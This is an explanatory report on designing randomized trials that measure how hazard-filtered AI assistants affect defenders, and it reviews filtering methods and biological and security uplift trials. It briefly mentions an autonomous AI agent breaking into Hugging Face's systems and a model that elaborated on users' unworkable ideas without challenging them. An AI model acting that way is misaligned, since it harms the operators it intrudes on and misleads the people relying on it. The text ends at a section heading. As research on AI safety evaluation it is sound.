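# Randomized Trials of Defender Productivity with Hazard-Filtered AI Assistants

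## What hazard filtering removes and what a defender trial would measure

Hazard filtering removes text about biological, chemical or cyber hazards from an AI model's training data. Developers do this so that the model gives little help to someone who wants to start an outbreak or break into a network. But defenders, the vetted professionals who protect against these hazards, use much of the same text. A filtered assistant may therefore be worse at the part of a vaccine researcher's or malware analyst's job that matters most. Researchers could measure how much worse with the kind of randomized trial they already use to test whether AI helps would-be attackers.

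Evo 2 is a model that predicts DNA sequences in roughly the way a chatbot predicts text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on genomes from across the living world, except for viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group of organisms that includes humans. Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations on bacterial and human proteins about as well as leading protein models, but its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans showed no correlation with laboratory measurements. Brixi and colleagues regard this as the exclusion working as intended. A virologist who has just sequenced a new strain of a human virus during an outbreak could therefore use Evo 2 to help with the patient's genome, but not to estimate which of the virus's mutations matter.

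In *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) call such exclusions a "safety-driven blind spot". They trained their own virus model, LucaVirus, which identified protein-coding sequence with 93.8% accuracy in their tests, against 74.3% for the smaller version of Evo 2. LucaVirus also has a different architecture and learns from protein sequences as well as genetic ones, so the gap does not measure the effect of filtering alone. Neither paper records whether any laboratory worked more slowly because it lacked a better model, which can only be learned by observing people at work.

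### How developers filter training data

The knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. A health agency needs to understand how a pathogen spreads to stop it, and an engineer needs to understand how attackers exploit a software flaw to patch it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, point out that a single AI system may support outbreak response at the start of a week and raise a biosecurity concern by the end. They list diagnostic laboratories, biosafety officers, agricultural-health authorities and the teams that screen orders for synthetic DNA among those who reduce biological risk in practice.

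Filtering happens before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. The developer scores each document for how hazardous it looks, removes those that score above a threshold, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored documents with a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. A much larger model classified slightly better in their tests, but it would have cost too much to run on all the training data.

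The developer's choice of threshold matters a great deal to defenders because a low threshold catches more ordinary science along with more hazardous text. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive filter did its main damage in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to a biological defender's work. They also say that how precisely anyone can target harmful information is an open question, since so much of it has legitimate uses.

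A cruder filter shows how the damage happens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A trained classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version of the pipeline skipped that review and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. "Pathogen" was on the list, so the filter could have removed a good deal of public-health writing along with the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

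Some developers are working on another method, in which they steer hazard knowledge into one part of the network during training and later switch that part off. Both methods produce a hazard-filtered assistant. The fair comparison is with a full-knowledge assistant that is as similar as possible but with the hazard knowledge left in.

### How unlearning, refusal and blocking differ from filtering

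A filtered assistant can look much like one that a developer has made safe another way, but a defender would run into different problems with each.

In unlearning, the developer trains the model on unfiltered data and then tries to remove the hazard knowledge. This might involve further training that pushes the model away from correct answers, or a technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material. Unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge in the model. Chen and colleagues note that people can still extract it, and that unlearning may damage useful abilities.

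O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions on sensitive biology together with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models used the passage and did well, but filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking, an unlearning method, did badly even with the passage. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to a modern assistant. If it does, a vaccine researcher who has the right paper can give it to a filtered assistant and recover much of the lost help, but she may not be able to do this with an unlearned assistant.

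Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in the model. Classifier blocking also leaves it there, but a separate program screens the requests or the answers and either stops the flagged ones or passes them to a weaker model. Defenders already run into safeguards of this type. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The responders first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' guardrails blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and reports that it did in hours what would usually take days.

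In this incident, the Hugging Face team knew at once that the guardrails had blocked it, and it went elsewhere. A filtered assistant would probably have processed the logs and produced an analysis, leaving the responders to notice anything missing or wrong. The incident is therefore not evidence about filtering, and a trial of filtering has to measure the quality of the finished work as well as the time it took.

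Filtering is also harder to reverse than blocking. A provider can lift a block for customers it trusts, and Trump and colleagues describe an OpenAI program that gives selected biodefense developers and government partners access to its life-science models. If a model was trained without the hazardous text, the provider would have to maintain a second model trained on the unfiltered data for defenders, or supply the missing knowledge another way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest databases of dual-use material that only trusted users' assistants could access.

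### Turning the misuse trial round

A randomized trial measures how a tool affects people's work, separately from differences in who chooses to use it. If a researcher simply compared security analysts who use AI with those who avoid it, any difference might come from the AI or from keener analysts having adopted it first. A randomized trial instead randomly assigns participants to conditions, called arms. With enough participants, the people in each arm will be similar in skill, experience and enthusiasm. The comparison group then provides an estimate of what would have happened to the others under the alternative condition, which nobody can observe directly.

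Researchers often call trials of AI access "uplift" trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, argues against the word because it presumes an improvement, and in favor of "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The neutral term suits a study of filtering because filtering might slow a defender down, make no difference or even help. It could help if the full-knowledge assistant was unreliable on hazards and the defender had been trusting it too much.

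In a misuse trial, researchers measure what AI adds for a would-be attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* is an example. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it to estimate the effect of AI access on attackers below expert level, and 157 participants worked through cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. In a defender trial, researchers would measure what filtering takes away from a professional who still has an assistant. If Y stands for the result of a piece of work, such as the hours it takes or the score it earns, the two quantities are:

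- Misuse trial: Y(attacker with AI) − Y(attacker without AI)
- Defender trial: Y(defender with hazard-filtered assistant) − Y(defender with full-knowledge assistant)

A defender trial studies working professionals instead of people who stand in for attackers, and it compares the filtered assistant with a full-knowledge one instead of with no assistant. Suppose, using invented figures, that a malware analyst needs 10 hours to write up an incident unaided, 6 hours with a full-knowledge assistant and 6.6 hours with a filtered one. A researcher who kept the misuse design and compared the filtered assistant with no assistant would report a saving of 3.4 hours and miss the 0.6 hours that filtering adds. Researchers usually express this slowdown as a time ratio, the typical time with the filtered assistant divided by the typical time with the full-knowledge one. Here the ratio is 6.6 / 6, or 1.10,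 so the analyst takes 10% longer with the filtered assistant.

The same example suggests why a defender trial could be the harder of the two to run. Having an assistant saves the analyst 4 hours, while the filter adds 36 minutes to her work. Ordinary variation between analysts can easily hide a difference that small.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that researchers state a finding together with the people, condition, outcome, comparison and period to which it applies. For example, a defender trial might report that, among vetted malware analysts working on a fixed set of incidents over two weeks, assignment to the hazard-filtered assistant lengthened the typical task by 10% compared with the full-knowledge assistant. A vaccine researcher could infer very little from that result about the filter's effect on her own work.

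### Why benchmark scores cannot answer the question

Most of the evidence so far on the drawbacks of filtering comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that a model answers by itself. Both Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lowered scores on hazardous knowledge with little or no loss of general ability. These results don't measure how much filtering would hinder defenders, because no defenders take part in a benchmark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* states in its glossary that a model's high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks. By the same reasoning, a low score does not reliably predict how much worse they will do.

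The main reason is that professionals can compensate for what a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues remark that if a search tool can give a filtered model hazardous information, a person could often get it from the tool directly. They are writing about attackers, but the remark applies more strongly to defenders, who have training, reference works and colleagues to consult.

The same drop in a benchmark score can have very different effects on working time, as another invented example shows. Suppose the malware analyst's six-hour write-up raises five questions that depend on the filtered knowledge, and filtering cuts the assistant's accuracy on such questions from 80% to 50%. She should expect 1.5 more wrong answers (5 × 0.30). If she spots each one and looks up the right answer in 8 minutes, she loses 12 minutes, and the time ratio is 372 / 360, or about 1.03. If she notices none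 of them until a reviewer sends the work back, and each then takes an hour to fix, she loses 90 minutes and the ratio is 1.25. If the reviewer misses them too, the ratio stays at 1.00 but the report contains the errors.

Benchmarks can also miss losses altogether. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed enough data to affect the model in unpredictable ways that standard tests would not detect. A model might keep its score on school biology and still write a weaker biosafety assessment, because that task requires combining many scattered pieces of knowledge that no multiple-choice question tests together.

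As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomizes defenders between a hazard-filtered assistant and a full-knowledge one. The defender trial is therefore a proposal, although most of its parts exist separately. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues have trained matched models with and without filtering. Misuse trials provide a method for measuring how AI affects human performance, and other researchers have randomly assigned security analysts to work with or without an AI agent. There is also some demand for the results. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that its safeguards are meant to help defenders while limiting misuse, and Trump and colleagues want a public record of which defensive tasks improve when defenders get early access to a powerful model. A defender trial would extend that record to tasks that get worse when a developer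 filters the training data.

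## The biological misuse trials that supply the design

Researchers have been running misuse trials in biology since about 2024, and most of them compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. The first trials were planning exercises. RAND had small teams play attackers and plan a hypothetical biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of studies in this field, lists it as a randomized comparison of 15 teams with a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about two times in three. In the same year as the RAND study, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On ten-point scales, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. For students,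 the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Graders in both studies marked written plans. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that being able to describe a biological procedure is very different from being able to carry it out, especially for someone without training. Several later trials have therefore taken place in laboratories.

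### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest of these trials ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate so nobody produced anything dangerous.

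An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI arm and 76 to an internet arm. The internet arm could use search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and videos, but firewalls blocked every known AI tool. The AI arm had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous answers. The researchers also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask outside experts for help.

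The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out what to do, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed.

Hong and colleagues had fixed the primary outcome in advance as completion of the three middle tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the order. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it also provides little evidence against a benefit.

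In cell culture, by contrast, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet arm, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, although excluding people who stopped attending loses some of random assignment's protection against bias. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues treat time to success as a rough measure of efficiency, because participants could work on several tasks in parallel. A defender trial with speed as a main outcome would need to time each task separately.

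Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a prespecified one.

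They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. Their model put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped novices start and make progress, though it did not clearly help them finish.

One reason may be that novices could not tell when the AI was wrong. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. People in the AI arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but both groups asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. If a defender trial measured only how quickly people submitted their work, researchers could mistake faster submission for higher productivity.

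Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who sent more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. People's opinions of an assistant are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they accomplish with it.

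### Novices at a computer, and a pilot at Los Alamos

AI made a much larger difference in a trial done entirely at the computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The study gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. As at Active Site, in one condition they had several leading models and the internet, and in the other they had only the internet.

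The study combined two designs. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had scientific backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed a single long task. The first design compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but the researchers fixed the order of conditions instead of randomizing it.

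Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices with AI but describe it as "4.16× more accurate". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure in almost the same words. A person who answers 5% of questions correctly has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy itself would give 21%. Zhang and colleagues' adjusted figures are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which makes accuracy roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is still very large, but a trial should report plain quantities, such as hours or the share of correct answers, beside any ratio so that readers don't misread it.

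AI failed to help on only one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem. The internet-only group scored 0.58 on it and the AI group 0.53, which are statistically similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key published paper, so participants had to read instead of search. This explanation is uncertain because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. But it is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models can use hazard information when someone supplies it. Filtering may therefore hinder defenders most when they have to find the right papers themselves.

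The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with AI scored 0.25. This is another reason not to infer people's performance from a model's benchmark score.

The Active Site and Scale AI results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models, which came from the same three companies and largely the same generation. Among defenders, a malware analyst spends nearly all day at a computer, while a vaccine researcher divides her time between the computer and the lab bench. A trial of only one of these jobs could find that filtering reduces productivity by a very different amount than a trial of the other would.

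The earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly assigned ten employees without laboratory experience to use either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favorable to AI about a quarter of the time. The control group's total after a second attempt is unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of five, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

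The pilot is more useful for its design advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, and scoring each segment by objective measurements rather than an observer's impression. Some participants also complained that the model's long answers slowed them down, so even correct answers can delay the user.

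### Trials with PhD biologists

AI developers have also run trials, which they usually describe in system cards, the safety-test reports released with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, evidently not counting OpenAI's 2024 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

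*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the results as ratios to the control group, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These figures suggest that the Sonnet group scored about two-thirds as well as the Opus group. A defender trial needs this kind of comparison between two assistants, although groups of ten or fewer can give only a very rough estimate. The same paper lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of 30 experts in three arms, which used versions of Claude 3 with and without harmlessness training and found no significant effect.

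The most informative recent trial is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs, but without expertise in biological weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders scored the protocols using a 96-point guide that included checks for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

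Biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's, but nobody wrote a protocol without a critical error. Anthropic does not mention random assignment, so differences between the groups' biologists might explain some of the gap.

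The card also shows why both assistants must be in the same trial. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, in the later one. Opus 4.6 may not have been any worse, since the earlier participants were different people and could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. A researcher who compared this year's results for a filtered assistant with last year's for a full-knowledge one could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of filtering.

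Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a biologist directing it. These runs averaged 4.0 critical errors, about as many as the biologists who used the model made. If assistants come to do most of the work on a defensive task, any capability lost to filtering may directly worsen the finished product, unless the defender catches the resulting errors.

An expert might not catch the model's mistakes. In a separate exercise for the same card, more than a dozen specialists probed the model, and several concluded that it helps users most with the subjects they know least about. One cautioned that it may only seem that way because people find it harder to recognize mistakes outside their own field. In a second trial with ten PhD biologists, graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

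Developers now have more reason to study experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the model could already help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has not settled whether the model can replace rare expert talent. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants. The methods developers work out for studying experts in misuse trials would also be useful for studying defenders.

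### What practitioners find difficult

Published reports often leave out what went wrong in a trial, or what the researchers had to give up to run it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of this in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* by interviewing people who had run human uplift studies. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the 16 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company.

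The interviews covered 16 studies, and all but one were randomized trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Six studies were about biology, and the rest covered fields such as cybersecurity, medicine and software engineering. The median study had 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues sorted what they heard into nine challenges.

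| Challenge | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Measurement | A trial can include only some of the ways in which people might do the real task. |
| Control conditions | Ordinary software now includes AI, so "without AI" is hard to define. |
| Recruitment | Real attackers will not take part, and specialists' time is expensive. |
| AI literacy | People differ in how well they use AI, and they improve over time. |
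| Intervention fidelity | A developer can change the model or its safeguards during the trial. |
| Interference | Participants share what they learn across arms, or use AI tools that their arm excludes. |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know whether they have AI, and what they expect of it can affect how they work. |
| Documentation | Commercial and security concerns keep methods and results out of public reports. |
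| Interpretation | A result describes one model at one time, but people use it to make decisions about later ones. |

Some of these challenges would be easier to handle in a defender trial. The control condition is simpler to define because researchers choose the assistant for each arm. They can also prevent the models from changing by running both on their own servers. This was not possible in Active Site's trial, where the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Paskov and colleagues regard such changes as the only challenge specific to language models, since a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

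Misuse researchers have to recruit students or biologists as stand-ins for attackers, and they can never be sure how good the substitution is. In a trial of defender productivity, researchers can recruit actual defenders if those defenders can spare the time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study lawyers but had to settle for law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

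Interference, however, could be worse in a defender trial. Although Active Site's participants used study laptops in a supervised laboratory, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use. A defender who gets a poor answer from the filtered assistant may have another assistant open, and may consider using it part of doing the job properly.

### What carries over to a defender trial

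Researchers can reuse random assignment almost unchanged. Active Site's statistician used a public source of random numbers, so anyone can check that nobody tampered with the assignment. Researchers could use the same method to assign analysts to assistants.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results, matters at least as much. Because Hong and colleagues did this, a reader can tell that 5.2% against 6.6% was the result they had promised to report and that the 1.42 estimate came later. Preregistration still allows changes. They lowered the success threshold for the virus task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, and they replaced a statistical test that was unsuitable for so few successes, but they made both changes before they knew who had been in which arm. In a defender trial,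 measuring speed, accuracy and completeness on a dozen tasks would produce 36 comparisons. Without preregistration, a developer who wanted to show that its filter was harmless, or a critic who wanted to show the opposite, could probably find a comparison that supported the claim and report only that one.

Stepwise scoring also suits defender trials. At Active Site, pass-or-fail scoring hid most of the participants' progress, and scoring 22 smaller steps revealed it. Anthropic's scoring guide separates points from critical errors, because a document can earn most of the points and still be useless. For example, an incident report might describe an intrusion in great detail but miss the stolen password that will let the intruder back in. Zhang and colleagues asked participants at regular intervals for their best answer so far. Doing the same with defenders could show whether people using a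 filtered assistant reach the right answer later or never reach it.

Independent grading is the fourth part worth keeping. Active Site's assessors did not know which arm a sample came from, and Anthropic has used outside graders for some of its trials. Grading a biosafety assessment takes human judgment, unlike counting living cells with a laboratory instrument, so graders who work for the developer or have firm views about filtering could shift the result without meaning to.

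### What has to change

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes two uses of the word "uplift". In safety research it means that AI makes people more capable, usually with the worry that this creates risk. In research on human performance it means a measurable increase in what people get done. A defender trial takes its design from safety research but needs to measure how much more people get done.

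The participants in a defender trial are experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI is more likely to give experts in a field speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than wholly new abilities. Most experienced defenders would finish most of their tasks with either assistant, so the share who finish would reveal little about filtering. The harm from filtering would appear in how long they took and what they missed. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise misuse researchers to pick a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because that leaves the most room for AI to help. A researcher studying defenders instead needs tasks that people can complete well with the full-knowledge assistant, which leaves room for them to do worse with the filtered one.

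The novice trials cannot show whether experts would lose more or less than novices when a developer filters the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI because they ask better questions and recognize bad answers. Asking better questions gives experts more to lose from filtering, but recognizing bad answers helps them notice the loss and make up for it. Only a trial with experts can show which effect is larger.

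The control arm changes from no AI to a second assistant. Misuse research has some precedent for this, because developers of open-weight models want to know whether a new model adds to the risk from models that anyone can already download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares the company's Beam model with twelve other open models on biology benchmarks. Unlike competing models, a hazard-filtered assistant and its full-knowledge counterpart should differ in only one way. The gap between them may therefore be smaller than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and harder to detect.

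Misuse researchers also try to find out how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. Anthropic used versions of its models without safeguards. Copying these arrangements could mislead a defender researcher, who wants to know what happens in ordinary use. Active Site's ban on messaging suits the study of a lone attacker, but a malware analyst whose assistant can't help her will normally ask a colleague. A defender trial that forbids this will probably exaggerate how much filtering reduces productivity. Intensive training could also exaggerate it, by helping people get more from the full-knowledge assistant than they would at work.

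Ordinary use of an assistant also includes being misled by it. Zhang and colleagues concluded from watching novices that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals. They reasoned that people recognize a refusal and look elsewhere, while a wrong answer makes them confident and wastes their time. They did not test this in a separate experiment. If they are right, the same would happen to a defender whose filtered assistant guesses at something it never learned. A researcher should therefore leave such answers in the trial and let participants deal with them as they would at work.

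When a misuse trial finds no significant effect, people may take it as proof that AI gives attackers no help. The same mistake in a defender trial would be to conclude that filtering does not slow defenders down, and a developer might then filter more aggressively. In an invented example, a trial of malware analysts finds a time ratio of 1.08 with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.24. The slowdown is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a ten-hour investigation taking 12.4 hours, which could matter a great deal while an intruder is still in the network.

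Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding before the trial how large a loss they would accept, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. If they had set the margin at a time ratio of 1.10, they would have to report that they had not shown the filter to be acceptable, because the interval extends well beyond 1.10. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI increased success, which made sense for a study of misuse. Researchers studying defenders should report both ends of the interval, because filtering could slow people down or speed them up.

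A carelessly run trial is more likely to suggest, wrongly, that the filter does little harm to defenders' productivity. A real difference between the arms becomes harder to detect if participants secretly use another assistant, graders score inconsistently, or the tasks do not require the filtered knowledge.

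## Existing trials of AI assistance for security staff

Researchers have run several trials in which security or IT staff worked with or without an AI assistant. Many participants came from security operations centers, where analysts watch an organization's systems for intrusions and investigate alerts. Microsoft ran three of the largest trials, all on its own products. A fourth tested a product whose seller supported the study.

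### Microsoft's trial with security professionals

Copilot for Security is an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's security software. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono et al., 2024) reports tests of it on 149 novices in October 2023 and on 147 professionals the following winter. The professionals came through a staffing agency, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience. Everyone investigated two simulated attacks, a ransomware intrusion and an email fraud, using Microsoft's standard tool for handling alerts. A randomly chosen half also had Copilot.

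Three of the four tasks used multiple-choice questions worth five points each. Participants had to work out what the attacker's scripts did, establish the facts of the incident and choose a response. In the fourth task, they wrote a summary of the incident. Security experts had listed 15 key facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model counted how many of them appeared in each participant's summary.

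On the multiple-choice questions, professionals with Copilot averaged 9.74 points out of 15, against 9.07 for those without it, a gain of 7%. Script analysis was the only section with a clear difference (3.97 against 3.54). The section averages add up to 10.07 and 9.64, which would make the gain about 4%. The totals may differ because Edelman and colleagues excluded people who scored worse than guessing, and may have excluded different people from different calculations.

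The summaries differed much more. Those by Copilot users contained 6.95 of the 15 facts on average, 49% more than the control group's 4.67. But Copilot users could paste in Copilot's own summary, and nobody instructed the grading model to check for unsupported claims, so invented facts would not have lowered a summary's content score.

Copilot users finished 22% faster overall. Because a group can finish quickly by guessing, Edelman and colleagues also estimated the time saved at equal accuracy. They fitted a line to the control group's results, used it to predict how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's score, and compared the prediction with the Copilot group's actual time. For example, suppose the control group averages 60 minutes and each extra point is associated with 3 more minutes. If the Copilot group scores one point higher, its time is compared with 63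 minutes.

By this method, Copilot users took 23.1% less time overall. Their largest saving was 46.2%, on the summary, and their worst result was on the response task, where they were 26.3% slower. Edelman and colleagues think they were slower because the task was very short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. In a defender trial, a difference in loading time between the two assistants could easily be mistaken for an effect of filtering.

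Novices gained 35% in accuracy, far more than professionals, and saved 25.9% of their time, about the same as professionals. The novices believed Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of its members gave up.

The published figures for novices also vary. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports gains of 44% in accuracy and 151% in summary content for what appears to be the same group, while the white paper reports 35% and 80%. The white paper mentions changes to data cleaning and grading since an earlier draft, which may explain the gap. If so, decisions made after the data came in nearly halved the summary-content gain, one of the main results.

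### IT administrators and phishing reports

Microsoft repeated the design with people who manage employees' accounts and devices, recruiting freelancers online. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports results from 181 of them. The tasks were to find out why sign-ins had failed, explain the effects of device policies and diagnose devices that didn't comply with policy. Participants earned $70 for an honest attempt at about two hours of work, and up to $130 if they were among the fastest and most accurate.

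The Copilot group scored 6.97 out of 11, 34.53% higher than the control group's 5.18. At equal accuracy, Copilot users took 29.79% less time. As in the first trial, the gains were largest in written answers, where a language model again counted key facts. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy gain was not statistically significant and Copilot users took 25% longer. Much of that delay was on the first multiple-choice question, so Bono and Xu suspect that people were still learning to use the tool.

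About half of the participants had a year or less of experience with device management. Participants could use any other tools they liked, and 25% of the control group reported using another AI tool, usually ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Copilot adds to the tools people would otherwise use, which is closer to the choice an employer faces than a comparison with no AI would be.

The largest reported effects come from a trial of phishing triage, in which analysts decide whether emails reported by employees are malicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and Bono scored the verdicts against those of expert graders. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails the agent labeled malicious at the front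 of the queue. Another group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that AI was involved, and the control group saw them in random order.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts never see it. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono later calculated the result as if they had seen only the flagged ones. If 12 of every 100 emails are malicious and the agent flags exactly those, the analyst reads 12 emails instead of 100. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue. Over the full queue, analysts with the agent took 11% less time than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

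The 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, measured by F1 score, depends on the same assumption. The F1 score combines the share of malicious emails that analysts catch with the share of their alarms that are correct. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so analysts who saw only flagged ones would have had no harmless emails to misjudge. When Bono assumed an agent that missed a fifth of malicious emails and was wrong in a fifth of its alarms, the improvement fell to 48%. When Bono also assumed that malicious emails were more common, at one in five, the productivity gain fell to 3.1 times.

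To test how an agent's mistakes affect analysts, Bono put one malicious email in each queue with a false verdict, attributed to the agent, that it was harmless, and a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. This is his most useful result for a defender trial, because a hazard-filtered assistant that labels malicious code harmless when it doesn't recognize the technique could mislead a malware analyst in the same way.

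### The Cloud Security Alliance study

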